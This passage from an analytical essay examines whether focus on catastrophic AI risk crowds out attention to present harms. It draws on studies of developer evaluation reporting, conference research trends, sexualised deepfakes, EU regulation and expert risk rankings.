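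Talking about present harms may even be a better way to get people's attention than warning of catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, while warnings of extinction have not produced a lasting public movement. They base this partly on testing messages on 1,063 people.

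### What developers reported

The evidence on companies is more worrying. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model. It scored each report from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation) on seven subjects. The table shows yearly averages for five of these subjects, calculated from the quarterly scores and weighted by the number of models.

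| Subject | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Reporting on bias fell by about a third between 2023 and 2024, while reporting on sensitive content, the subject closest to toxicity, held up better. Privacy scores had always been low. Some of the decline could come from new developers who publish very little, but Reuel and colleagues found a decline within individual companies too, including Meta, Google and Anthropic. Meta described its bias tests in detail for models up to Llama 2 but only vaguely for its most recent release.

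Reporting may have fallen more than testing, since companies can run tests without publishing the results. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who worked for developers. One at a for-profit company said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company downplayed it because of the political climate. This person also said evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, affect business measures or are required by regulation. Another said companies had stopped reporting environmental costs because they didn't want to look bad.

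These reasons are commercial and political, and none involves weapons. The timing doesn't fit displacement very well either, because the average score for environmental costs had already dropped to about 0.7 in the first half of 2023, before Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework. But Reuel and colleagues left biosecurity tests out of their data, so they can't show whether staff moved from one kind of test to the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises a similar doubt about the wider argument that talk of existential risk increases investment and hype, since ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the fear.

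Outside researchers fill part of the gap. Their evaluations averaged 2.64 for detail, compared with 0.77 for developers' own. The comparison favors outside researchers, because a paper entered the data only if it evaluated one of the seven subjects, while a developer's report counted even if it evaluated none. Outside researchers also can't measure the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content, because only developers have that information, and only about 15 of the 186 developer reports mentioned those conditions.

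Two studies of model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models, found different emphases. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, searched the documentation of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found terms related to CBRN hazards for 256 models and terms related to bias for 183. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) found that discrimination and toxicity made up 44 per cent of the risks named in a broader collection of cards from 2024 and earlier. The later count might reflect a real shift towards weapons, or just the habits of the large developers whose models people download most. Developers may also mention a risk without anyone having tested for it.

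For the most advanced models, the gap in reported results extends beyond social harms. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) found that almost all leading developers publish results on tests of ability, but few do so on tests of responsible AI. According to AI News, most of these models had no reported results on the tests of fairness, security or human agency that Stanford tracked. The lack of security results suggests that companies did not simply swap fairness for security.

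The frontier safety frameworks show the narrowing most clearly, because most have no threshold for discrimination. But a framework can include one. NVIDIA's framework lists discrimination at scale as a hazard, as Stelling and colleagues note, and requires an independent ethics committee to review serious cases. Cohere's covers discriminatory results from ordinary use.

### Two fields at the same conferences

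Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total. Ethics papers, which cover subjects such as discrimination and privacy, lost their lead over safety papers, but their number grew from 318 to 1,213 and their share stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. Their share fell to 4.2 per cent at the machine learning and language conferences.

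Catastrophic hazards did not dominate the published research either. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about biological risk, dangerous abilities, model deception or keeping models under control. Nearly three-quarters dealt with how models work internally, how to attack them or how to train them to behave. Companies may do most of their research on weapons privately, so conference papers are a poor guide to total effort.

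Silva and Oduro's more serious finding is that safety and ethics research rarely overlap. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, and eight mentioned race. They had told the classifier to count most work on social bias as ethics, so some of this separation follows from the definitions. But they also checked the wording of abstracts in both fields, and of 254 papers focused on race, three described racial harm as a safety problem. Even research showing that detoxification harms speakers of African American English was classified as ethics, although a safety measure caused the harm.

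### Sexualised images of real people

In early 2026 people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Such an image can do lasting damage to the person it shows, but these images would not reach the usual thresholds for catastrophic harm, however many were made. California's SB 53, for example, bases its threshold on the deaths, injuries and financial damage from a single incident. Images of a million different people would count as separate incidents, each far below that threshold.

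Sexual deepfakes of minors are common. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which one in 17 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 said someone had targeted them with deepfake nude images. The United States has roughly 21 million people of that age, so if the survey is representative, about 1.2 million have experienced this. The national centre that collects reports of child sexual exploitation received more than 440,000 involving AI-generated material in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in 2023–2024. Companies may also have started looking harder for this material, so the rise in reports probably overstates the rise in abuse.

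Neglect only partly explains why safeguards are weak. Generating sexual images of children is illegal in the United States even as a test, so developers can't red-team a model by asking for them. Some test with harmless substitutes, and others don't test at all. Removing abusive images from the training data isn't enough either, because a model can combine concepts it learned separately. Kale and colleagues trained models on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people wearing glasses, and the models could then draw blonde people wearing glasses even though the training data included no such pictures. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine those too.

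Secrecy laws similarly obstructed testing for nuclear weapons risks, so the American government had its own cleared staff test Claude for a year. Kale and colleagues want approved institutions to be able to test for child abuse imagery in a comparable way. Police already have the legal authority to run such tests but may lack the money or technical skill. This difference between the two cases is better evidence of unequal priorities than any count of papers. The ban on generating test images applies to images of children, so it doesn't excuse weak protection for adults.

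A European Union ban on AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It is too new to have an enforcement record. The National Law Review reported in July that the AI Act amendment containing the ban also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those systems include many used in hiring, so European lawmakers acted quickly against one present harm while delaying protection from another.

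In American enforcement, too, catastrophic hazards have not simply displaced other harms. Eight states have sued OpenAI over psychological and other harm to users, while the White House accord on weapons and hacking is voluntary. Work on discrimination did lose ground in Washington, but mainly because the Trump administration did not want it done.

### Should catastrophe define safety?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whatever the size of the harm. They reject the common habit of reserving the term for research on catastrophes caused by future systems. They judge a definition by two purposes: explaining what the field's research has in common and helping to reduce harm.

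One argument against limiting the definition of safety to catastrophe is that it would exclude much of what safety researchers already do. Most technical safety research uses existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare a research community that judges every project by how much harm it would prevent with one that considers only catastrophic harm. They argue that the community focused on catastrophe would automatically put present harms last and exclude experts on those harms from political debates. It would also let companies talk about safety while resisting useful regulation. One objection is that catastrophic risks would get less attention if projects were judged by all the harm they prevent. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply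 that those risks would still come first if work on them prevented the most harm, though they suspect that it would not.

The argument about what the research has in common is convincing, but harms with the same cause can need different remedies. Toxicity filters miss politely worded instructions for a weapon, and judging those instructions takes a specialist. The argument about reducing harm depends on a community that always chooses the most useful project. Such a community would do best almost by definition, but funders can't measure usefulness that well, and a narrow field may do its own job better if others cover the rest. Silva and Oduro's figures suggest that others do study the rest, but that safety researchers seldom use that work.

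Even people who care only about catastrophe have a reason to take present harms seriously. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI already does could worsen other threats to humanity.

The case for ranking harms is that time and money are limited. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) cite an international risk management standard that recommends multiplying the size of a harm by its likelihood and devoting effort in proportion to the result. In late 2025, they asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks for the next five years. The experts gave ratings in three rounds and saw each other's answers between rounds.

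The experts gave their highest severity score, 3.49 out of 5, to three risks: weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous AI abilities, and reckless competition between developers. Concentration of power (3.47) and false information (3.44) were close behind. The experts therefore supported the companies' concern about weapons but not such a short list of hazards. When each expert could name three top concerns, 22 per cent chose disinformation and influence, a category close to the one OpenAI had removed from its framework that April.

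The ranking has weaknesses. The experts specialized in AI risk, so they may be more worried about it than most people, and they rated the severity only of risks they knew about. The scale rated a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion as equally catastrophic, which implies a value of $100,000 per life, far less than American agencies use. Sexual images of real people had no category of their own and appeared among the examples of fraud and manipulation.

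Even a perfect ranking of hazards wouldn't settle where to spend the next dollar. Suppose one hazard causes 1,000 expected deaths a year and another causes 100. If an extra million dollars would reduce the first by 0.1 per cent or the second by 5 per cent, it would prevent one death from the larger hazard or five from the smaller. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which risks would be easiest to reduce. Some measures against sexualised images look cheap by this standard. Kale and colleagues report that a simple text search finds nudification apps, yet search engines and app stores mostly do little to remove or hide them.
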